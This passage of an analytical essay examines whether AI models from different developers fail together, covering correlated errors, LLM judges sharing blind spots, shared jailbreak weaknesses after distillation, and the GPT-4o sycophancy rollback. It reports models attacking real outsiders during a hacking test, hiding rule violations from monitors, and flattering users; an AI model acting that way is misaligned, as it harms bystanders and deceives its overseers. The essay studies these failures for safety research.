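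The Cambridge survey's figures for financial firms can't be used in this formula because they show how many firms use each provider, not each model's share of the work.

### Which correlation to use

Everything so far depends on ρ, but no single value describes a set of models. In Kohli's tests, the average correlation between models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across four tasks. On one task, it rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when the models had to reason step by step. Kohli calls the results a snapshot of current models, and a new model or a change in training could make them outdated.

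Varying the instructions can lower the correlation a little. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, had models solve each problem several times. Rewording the prompt reduced the correlation between attempts in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by an average of 16%. A 16% reduction from a correlation of 0.5 would raise the ceiling from 2 to about 2.4.

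For alignment, the most important correlation is between rare, severe failures, and it may be higher than the correlation between ordinary benchmark errors. Ordinary errors have many small causes, some specific to one product. A severe failure usually has to get past a product's own checks, and a flaw nobody thought to test for may get past the checks of many products. This is only an argument, though, and medical data point the other way. According to *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, correlations within groups tend to rise as a condition becomes more common. For maternal deaths in five community trials, they were between 0 and 0.00051, but the paper also reports that estimates for such rare outcomes are unlikely to be reliable.

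A low correlation can also be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each of the 20 products has a 0.1% chance of a severe failure and ρ is 0.05. The products count as about ten independent trials. But if one product fails, each of the others has a 5.1% chance of failing too, about 50 times the usual chance. The effective number of trials describes how precisely people can estimate an average, not how likely many products are to fail together.

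Estimating ρ is difficult. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that estimates are often very imprecise when there are few groups. There are few leading models, and a severe failure may not have happened often enough to provide any estimate. Guittet and colleagues recommend calculating how results would change under different values of ρ. For the 20 products, the number of effective trials falls from 16.8 when ρ is 0.01 to 1.9 when ρ is 0.5. If a developer's safety case works only when ρ is near the low end of that range, the developer needs some evidence that ρ is that low.

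### Successive versions

When a developer releases ten versions of a model, the ten trials are correlated, because each version usually inherits much of its training, data and tests from the one before. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring versions, 0.64 between versions two steps apart, and so on. Under the general formula in *Designing Independent Variation*, the ten versions count as two independent releases. Further versions still add information, because their correlation with the oldest ones fades, but the developer needs about nine more to gain the equivalent of each additional independent release.

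Correlation does help researchers find out whether a fix worked. The difference between two outcomes has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the more two versions share, the less their other differences obscure the effect of the fix. At ρ = 0.8, that variance is a fifth of its value for two unrelated models. Sellam and colleagues describe a design in which researchers compare pairs of models that start from the same trained copy, one with a change and one without. Commercial releases rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a new version often contains other changes besides the fix.

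## Whether different models fail independently

The number of independent experiments depends on how strongly the models' failures are correlated. Suppose a hospital has models from two developers check every discharge letter. If only one model overlooks a mistake, the other will catch it, but a mistake that both overlook will reach the patient. Engineers faced the same problem decades before language models, when they tried to make software safer by writing several versions of the same program.

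### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Engineers assumed that programs written by different people would fail on different occasions.

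*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million.

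The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 127. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of the same tests. By chance, the two would probably never have failed together.

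About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes individual slips but leaves common misconceptions. The faults that survive developers' tests of AI models may be alike for the same reason.

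However, the same misconception can cause different failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

The experiment used short student programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of the method's supporters disputed even this, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method stayed rare outside safety-critical work because ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply, although ten versions written by one model all have the same author.

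### The same wrong answers

*Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in commercial AI services that classified text, images or speech. There were some inputs that every service got wrong. When one service improved, it seldom improved on these inputs, and mostly improved on ones that a competitor already classified correctly.

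Researchers can compare language models' mistakes directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test of their own. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, Helm, which had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs matched 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

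However, some of the agreement beyond what random choice would produce comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. If a question is worded so that anyone who misreads it will pick answer C, two unrelated models that misread it will both pick C. This makes no difference to the hospital, whose two models would still approve the same bad letter.

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design added about seven points each, and raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added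 about five. Some pairs agreed for no visible reason, such as a model from Google and one from the company Writer that matched on 99.9% of their shared errors, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

The researchers also simulated 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

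Estimates of quantities show much the same pattern. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of 15 small models, two models' errors on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.827. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. All 15 models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, but the correlation remained between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers removed that tendency.

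The study could not identify why the models made the same errors. The models may have learned from similar texts, the questions may mislead everyone, or the official answers may be wrong. Wrong official answers would be a particular problem for studies of accurate models, because every model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. An audit found likely mistakes in 5.5% of the official answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

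### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, because people cannot read them all. The judge is supposed to detect failures, the first step in learning from them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when the two models make similar mistakes.

Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will match in this sense on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If c is the share of questions on which they actually match and e is the share expected by chance, their similarity is

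(c − e) / (1 − e)

For models that match on 91% of questions, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models match no more often than independent ones would. The researchers refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise just because accurate models miss only the hardest questions and all models tend to make the same mistakes on those.

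Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges also marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

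Using a different model to check a model's work therefore solves only part of the problem. If the trend continues, more capable judges will share more blind spots with the models they check, and people will be less able to notice. However, both studies used questions with definite answers, and judges may recognise harmful actions more easily than subtle factual mistakes.

### A shared teacher

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can make models from different companies more alike. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured this similarity using attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model give a harmful answer. They counted how many different attacks it took to defeat every model in a group. The fewer attacks it took, the more the models' weaknesses overlapped.

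The researchers trained the models in each group on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of attacks needed fell each time.

| Group | Before | After the first teacher | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

In a third group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance to attack fell by only about 5%. A developer that tested only its own model would have seen little of the change.

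The counts are upper limits, because a better search might find attacks that defeat more models at once. Some of the fall may have come from the additional training, which can weaken a model's safeguards whichever model is the teacher. Attackers deliberately look for shared weaknesses, so these figures are better evidence of how badly a group could fail together than of how often it will in ordinary use.

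### Choosing models that differ

If models from different companies are not reliably different, a customer could measure how different they are and choose accordingly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried this with 38 models from 20 providers. They used a file-compression program to compare the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Such a program saves space by exploiting recurring patterns, so two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated texts do. The researchers shuffled each answer and compressed it again to estimate how much of the result came only from the answers' length and characters, then subtracted that part.

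They then found that pairs that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of benchmark questions. The average partial correlation, which held constant how accurate the models were and how much their answers differed in meaning, was −0.216, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but they could rule out zero on only four. When they used better methods of comparing meaning, the average weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. Even a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs that remains after these controls.

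Small differences between pairs can still add up in a group. Tieman and Markou chose the 200 most diverse groups, by their measure, from the 501,942 possible groups of five models and had each group vote. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability (11.4 per 100 questions, against 12.7) and slightly more correct ones (72.4 against 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

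Tieman and Markou think the benefit is modest partly because the available models differ so little. Variety also has a drawback if the more unusual model is worse. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the average error was 6.6% lower than for teams of copies of one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of its best member.

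After studying their students' programs, Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out how backup parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. An AI developer could similarly train a checking model on different data or reward it for different things, rather than buying whatever model a competitor sells.

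### What extra models cannot add

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves some limits on what such efforts can achieve. A monoculture is when many decision-makers use the same system, or systems that share key parts. The paper considers a developer that has one set of training data and wants to produce k models that rarely all fail the same person. If each model had its own independent data and a probability q of misjudging that person, all k would do so with probability qᵏ. With q at 10%, three models would all fail one time in a thousand. The paper examines how close the developer can come to that failure rate of qᵏ with a single set of data.

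Whether models fail independently depends on why they fail. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members repay reliably but look risky on paper. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants will contain nobody from that group about 37% of the time. Models trained on that sample may then all reject the group's members, because nothing in the data sets them apart from other applicants who look risky. Training 50 more models on the same sample would not help. A sample of about 4,600 would reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%.

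Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a developer wants the chance that all the models fail a particular person to be at most γ, then for some problems the amount of data needed grows in proportion to log(1/γ). This growth is slow, but no method can avoid the need for more data.

Failures can also come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. The same data would then produce a correct model on most runs, so retraining with new random choices helps. Cohen and colleagues show that the probability of a joint failure then shrinks exponentially with the number of models, provided the training method usually judges the person correctly and its judgment depends little on which sample it received. Dividing the data between two models can also make joint failures rarer, but each model then learns from less data.

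These theorems concern systems that make yes-or-no decisions, and the limit describes the worst case, so they do not give numbers for a language model. But the same distinction applies to language models. Chang and colleagues' models had the same data and safety training but were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which suggests that some safety failures depend on chance in training. Other failures may come from situations that hardly any developer's training covers, such as an agent working alone for several days. Using models from ten developers with the same gap in their data offers little more protection against those failures than using models from one.

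### Misaligned behaviour across developers

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. In an alignment failure, a model may know what its developer wants and still do something else. Models get most of their factual knowledge from pre-training, where developers use many of the same web pages. Their behaviour depends more on post-training, which may vary more between companies. If so, misaligned behaviour would be less correlated across models than factual errors are. But it could be more correlated if all the companies reward the same things, such as finishing a task.

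Developers clearly differ in how often their models misbehave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios. In one, a user cites experience at a start-up programme to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Individual models behaved well in 43% to 90% of scenarios, and 78% of pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain. But every model family was weak at resisting hostile inputs.

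Such averages do not show whether two models fail in the same scenarios. If each fails in 40% of scenarios, both could fail in the same 40%, or in only 16% if their failures are independent. Petrova and Burden found that models which did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, and *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. This is a correlation between tests, not between developers. It suggests that 20 alignment tests of one model provide less evidence than 20 independent tests would, but it does not show whether a second model would fail in the same scenarios.

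*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts and found 1,535 harmful responses. These fell on only 509 prompts, with an average of three models failing on each. If the models had failed independently and all prompts had been equally risky, at least one model would have failed on nearly 1,400 prompts. All seven failed on 18 prompts, whereas independent failures would be expected to produce no such prompts. Some of this clustering arises because certain prompts are more dangerous than others. About half of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but even if only those could cause a failure, independent failures would have occurred on about 1,250 prompts.

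So safety failures in these seven models were strongly correlated but rarely universal. Model family also mattered more than it did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimates. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed and none of the other four did, so a model from another developer would have helped.

Other experiments found differences between models. A model trained narrowly to write insecure computer code can behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), one model completed a sentence about a friend with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with advice to confront the person with a gun after training on insecure code. But only two of the 12 open models in the study showed such effects consistently. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), models broke the rules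 in roughly three-quarters of the test cases, but how they broke them depended on the model family. Some did so openly, while others hid the violation by taking a roundabout route, so a monitor designed to detect one kind may miss the other.

The most serious direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the institute then ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Six attempted the final stage of an attack on outsiders at least once. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in between 0.3% and 8%.

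Six of seven models also shared an inconsistency in a related experiment based on the original incident. They often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. All seven sometimes gave bad reasons for believing that the target was simulated, but the researchers found no clearly bad reasons for believing that it was real.

This shows that two rival developers have produced models with the same kind of fault. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model failed but not which scenarios several models failed, so the results do not measure a correlation. They also built the scenarios around a failure they already knew about. Some of the newer Anthropic models often suspected they were in an alignment test, which may have made them behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented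 results, so it might have behaved differently in a real setting.

A model with a low failure rate may still have the fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, not harm to outsiders. Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 also stopped mainly for practical reasons when they did stop. Models that now fail at very different rates may therefore share a tendency that only the more capable ones can act on, and their failures may become more alike as the others become more capable.

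## Whether learning needs variety

Models from rival developers often fail on the same cases, so using several of them offers less protection than it seems to. A hospital might reasonably keep only the better of its two models, and every other hospital might do the same. Each would be using the most accurate model available, but together they could still make worse decisions. They would also stop learning whether another model might have worked better.

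### How a more accurate ranking can do harm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can use a ranking made by its own recruiters or one made by an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list.

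Suppose three candidates would earn a firm $100,000, $50,000 and nothing. A recruiter ranks them correctly 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 53% of the time. Otherwise, each produces a random ranking. On average, the firms then earn the following amounts from their hires.

| Choice | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | $63,542 | $63,542 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | $64,729 | $63,104 |
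| Both use the algorithm | $63,250 | $63,250 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each earns $292 less than if both had used their own recruiters. The algorithm misleads both firms at once 47% of the time, whereas two independent recruiters both rank candidates at random only 25% of the time. If one recruiter overlooks the best candidate, the other may still hire that person.

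Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen with many kinds of ranking error. However accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that lowers the total quality of the people they hire. The proof needs two conditions. One is that the firm choosing second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The other is that if a committee had two jobs to fill and hired the first person on its list, it would do better on average by making a fresh list for the second job than by hiring the runner-up.

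The harm from sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one case with three candidates, it was about 4%. An algorithm much more accurate than the recruiters improves the outcome even if everyone uses it, and under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small, steady loss is hard to notice, because nothing breaks down and nobody meets the better candidates they missed.

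The hiring result applies only partly to alignment, because two firms cannot hire the same person but any number of developers can use the same training method. The incentive is still similar, because each developer has good reason to adopt the best method known today, even if all would benefit from somebody trying another.

### Exploring and exploiting

Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence, and exploring means trying a less certain option to learn about it. Computer scientists study this trade-off with imaginary slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. A player learns only about the machines they play. If the best machine happens to pay nothing the first few times, a player who always picks the machine with the best record so far will abandon it and never discover the mistake.

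A group can make this mistake because its members share results. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers who can work on a familiar treatment or a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which would happen 16% of the time. Once all four have seen both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and further work on the old one cannot reveal the error. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have put the chance at 56% and kept testing the new treatment.

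Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers. Those who saw only their neighbours' results took longer than those who saw everyone's, but they found the better treatment more often because a run of bad luck discouraged only a few people at a time. Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, found the same trade-off in simulations of groups working on complex problems. Fast communication improved the group's results in the short run and worsened them in the long run.

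Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the idea on 180 data scientists. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same prediction problem, such as forecasting a company's weekly sales. Over 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable in their own statistical model, or copy somebody else's. Participants in one group saw the group's four best models, while those in the other saw only the models of four neighbours.

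After the first round, the average model was 69% better in the fully connected groups, where participants saw everyone's work and 64% had immediately copied the leader. But the groups with restricted views found a better model in all eight trials. Their best models were 20% better on average, and in four trials they found the best possible one, which no fully connected group did. Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but the fully connected participants concentrated on one part of the problem.

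### When sharing helps a group

These results depend on what people share and how they use it. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed that Zollman's finding does not hold for all reasonable settings of the model (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). Brackbill and Centola's participants could not keep a worse model for a few rounds in the hope that it would lead to a better one, which made it easier to get stuck. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, well-connected groups did better.

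*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflict. In their simulations, an agent could copy a neighbour's solution or collaborate by asking what step the neighbour would take next from the agent's position. When agents only copied, sparse connections worked better, and on complex problems the best solution in a fully connected group was worse than the best solution when everyone worked alone. When agents only collaborated, full connections worked better. Groups could get much of the benefit of both by collaborating first and copying later.

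A company that builds its product on another company's model is copying in this sense, because it takes on the whole solution, including the parts it never examined. Two developers who discuss a failure and each try their own repair are collaborating. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) supports a similar distinction. In its experiment on 16-person networks, dense clusters of connections led people to find more varied information but form less varied theories. Developers may therefore gain from sharing reports of failures widely while working on different remedies.

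AI systems that do alignment research can also settle on the same few ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The agents ran their own experiments and shared their findings in a forum. When all nine started with the same instructions, they soon concentrated on a few ideas. In another team of nine, each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weight of the training examples. That team kept a wider range of ideas, improved faster and ended with better results.

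The comparison involved only one team of each kind, and the suggestions may have helped because they were good rather than because they were different. The first explanation is a little less likely given that, on other alignment problems, starting AI agents on experienced researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

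### The defence of a single system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. Raghavan had co-written the hiring result five years earlier. The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. The two reply that once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next has to hire someone else. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not the firms share a ranking.

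The simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which a fifth of applicants received no interview, does not contradict this, because it counted interviews, and any number of firms could interview the same person. But the defence works only where something limits the total. Nothing fixes the number of patients who receive a wrong dose, so a flaw in a shared medical model can harm more people without sparing anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to later research.

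Another objection is that a single algorithm gives applicants one target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants can also manipulate one of many algorithms, and that variety rewards those with the time and money to send more applications. They conclude that these considerations do not clearly favour either side.

They take the objections about information more seriously. Several independent judges know more between them than one judge of the same quality. But real judges share many errors, which reduces the advantage, and a firm that can profit from independent information has a reason to look for it. In one general model of firms that choose their own ranking methods, the best possible combined result is at most twice what the firms achieve by choosing for themselves, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes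 that, in a hiring market where firms take advice, sharing an algorithm does not seem to threaten overall welfare seriously.

A single system could also combine the estimates of separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, where each firm's estimate of a candidate was the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms made the best hires when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates. Separate rankings did nearly as well, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst. With ten firms, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16 for every firm in every decision, while a firm using only its own estimate uses a tenth of the available information.

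Perhaps the most compelling objection, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, concerns exploration. They modelled people who choose in turn between two options and always take the one with the better average so far. Over a long enough period, the group is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better if everyone sees all earlier results than if it is divided into groups that do not share results. Suppose each group has a 20% chance of giving up too early on the better option. If everyone is in one group, the chance that everyone gives up is 20%. With three independent groups it is 0.8%, and any group that persists can later inform the others. The chance is higher than 0.8% if all three start from the same misleading evidence.

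Several things weaken this objection in practice. Online platforms deliberately show some options they are unsure about so they can learn more, and people with unusual tastes explore without meaning to. Hiring also forces firms to explore, because they cannot all employ the same person. However, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring over 200 rounds, separate systems still learned more than an ordinary shared one. A shared system that began with everyone's information made better choices than the separate systems and learned roughly as much.

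Alignment methods are more like the two options than like job candidates, because one developer's use of a method does not stop another from using it. Nothing forces developers to try the second-best method, so the objection is stronger for alignment than for hiring.

Combining many systems may also be impractical, because somebody still has to collect the separate information and build the separate parts. Hedden and Raghavan note that this could defeat the purpose of having one algorithm. For AI models the gain may be modest, as it was for Tieman and Markou's deliberately diverse groups. And while a developer can average ten models' ratings of an answer, they usually cannot average two agents' plans for moving a company's records to a new database.

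### What a shared model makes easier

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm. With many algorithms, an unfair pattern could come from any of them, or from the order in which firms hire.

For AI models, the advantage comes partly from the number of conversations each model has. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, and its developer recognises the pattern after three reports. Over a million conversations, the developer has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least three cases. Now suppose ten developers each have a model with a different but equally rare fault, and each model has 100,000 conversations. Each developer can expect one case and has only an 8% chance of seeing at least three. These figures assume that users report every case, but a lower reporting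 rate would reduce the small developers' chances too.

Repair also takes less work with a shared model, because one team can correct it for all its users, while ten developers with ten different faults have to find and fix each of them. Many measurable faults seem repairable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods that reduced ten such failures, including deception and flattery, with little loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours.

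The agents could make progress because public benchmarks already existed for these failures. They could try a method, measure the result and try again. Without a reliable measure, many users or research agents may just repeat the same misjudgment.

### What a shared method puts at risk

Some failures come from a training method rather than from a particular model. Suppose every leading developer trains its models to give answers that human judges approve of, and this turns out to teach the models to hide problems the judges would dislike. Training a model on more of the judges' ratings would not fix this, and neither would switching to a competitor's model trained the same way. Developers would need a different training method, and someone would need to have already been working on one.

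An alternative that nobody has tried at full scale may take a long time to get working, even if it looks promising, and developers may need it urgently. For example, one of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents invented closed 78% of the gap between a weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

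Using the same AI systems for alignment research could reduce variety further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that research agents with the same weights and training may make related mistakes. Many of the agents' studies could then seem to support one another even though they all rest on the same error. Giving nine copies of a model different starting points makes their ideas more varied but does not remove their shared blind spots.

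Human scientists can also share an error for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake, which had done little harm. But if an advanced AI were wrongly judged safe, a developer could release it, and it might do serious harm before further research exposed the error. This is an argument about future systems, not a measured result, but it describes a case where waiting for feedback would be a poor way to choose between methods.

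### Which failures favour sharing and which favour variety

A shared model is better when failures are frequent, visible and repairable. If a model often confuses two medicines with similar names, pharmacists will notice and report it to one developer, whose correction can protect everyone. Keeping ten models would mostly delay the discovery. The total number of failures matters more than the rate per conversation, so a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 is still frequent if the model has a million conversations a day.

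Variety is more valuable for failures that are rare overall, affect a whole method or take a long time to appear. Suppose a tutoring model raises pupils' marks each term but leaves them less able to work alone after three years. If every school uses it, investigators have no comparison group, and the harm reaches a whole generation of pupils. If some schools used a different method, investigators could compare the results, and the other schools would have an alternative to switch to. The variety has to be in the method, though. Ten products built on one model would add almost nothing, because the number of separately trained models limits what people can learn about a training method.

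This benefit does not require users to be spread evenly across methods. In some of the slot-machine models that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, a small share of people willing to take risks explores enough for everyone. Most customers could therefore use the best available model while a few developers seriously tested different methods with enough users to show how they work in practice. But those developers would bear the costs, and everyone else would learn from their results for free. As Hedden and Raghavan observe, nobody buys a car that is probably worse just to gather information for future customers. Developers under pressure to release the best model this year have much the same reason to leave the exploring to someone else.

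## How a faulty update spreads and is withdrawn

When most customers use the best available model, an update to it affects nearly all of them. The harm from a faulty update depends on how quickly the developer notices the fault and how completely it can reverse the change. The best-documented case in AI is OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. A faulty update to a security program in July 2024 shows how much can still need repair after the developer withdraws an update.

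### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times a year through further post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. During training, several reward signals scored the model's answers on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked them.

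For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. It also tried to make better use of newer data and of the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

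OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four told them that users of this version were also more likely to come back every day.

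Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because test users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

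The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to please users would do well on a test of whether they liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the flattery was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began rolling the model back to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours and reached free users before paying ones (The Decoder, 2025).

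ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. How many of them the update affected is unknown.

### What OpenAI learned, and how

The episode met some of the six conditions for learning better than others.

1. Somebody noticed the failure. Users did so almost immediately, because the flattery was absurd enough to joke about. A milder form might have lasted for months.
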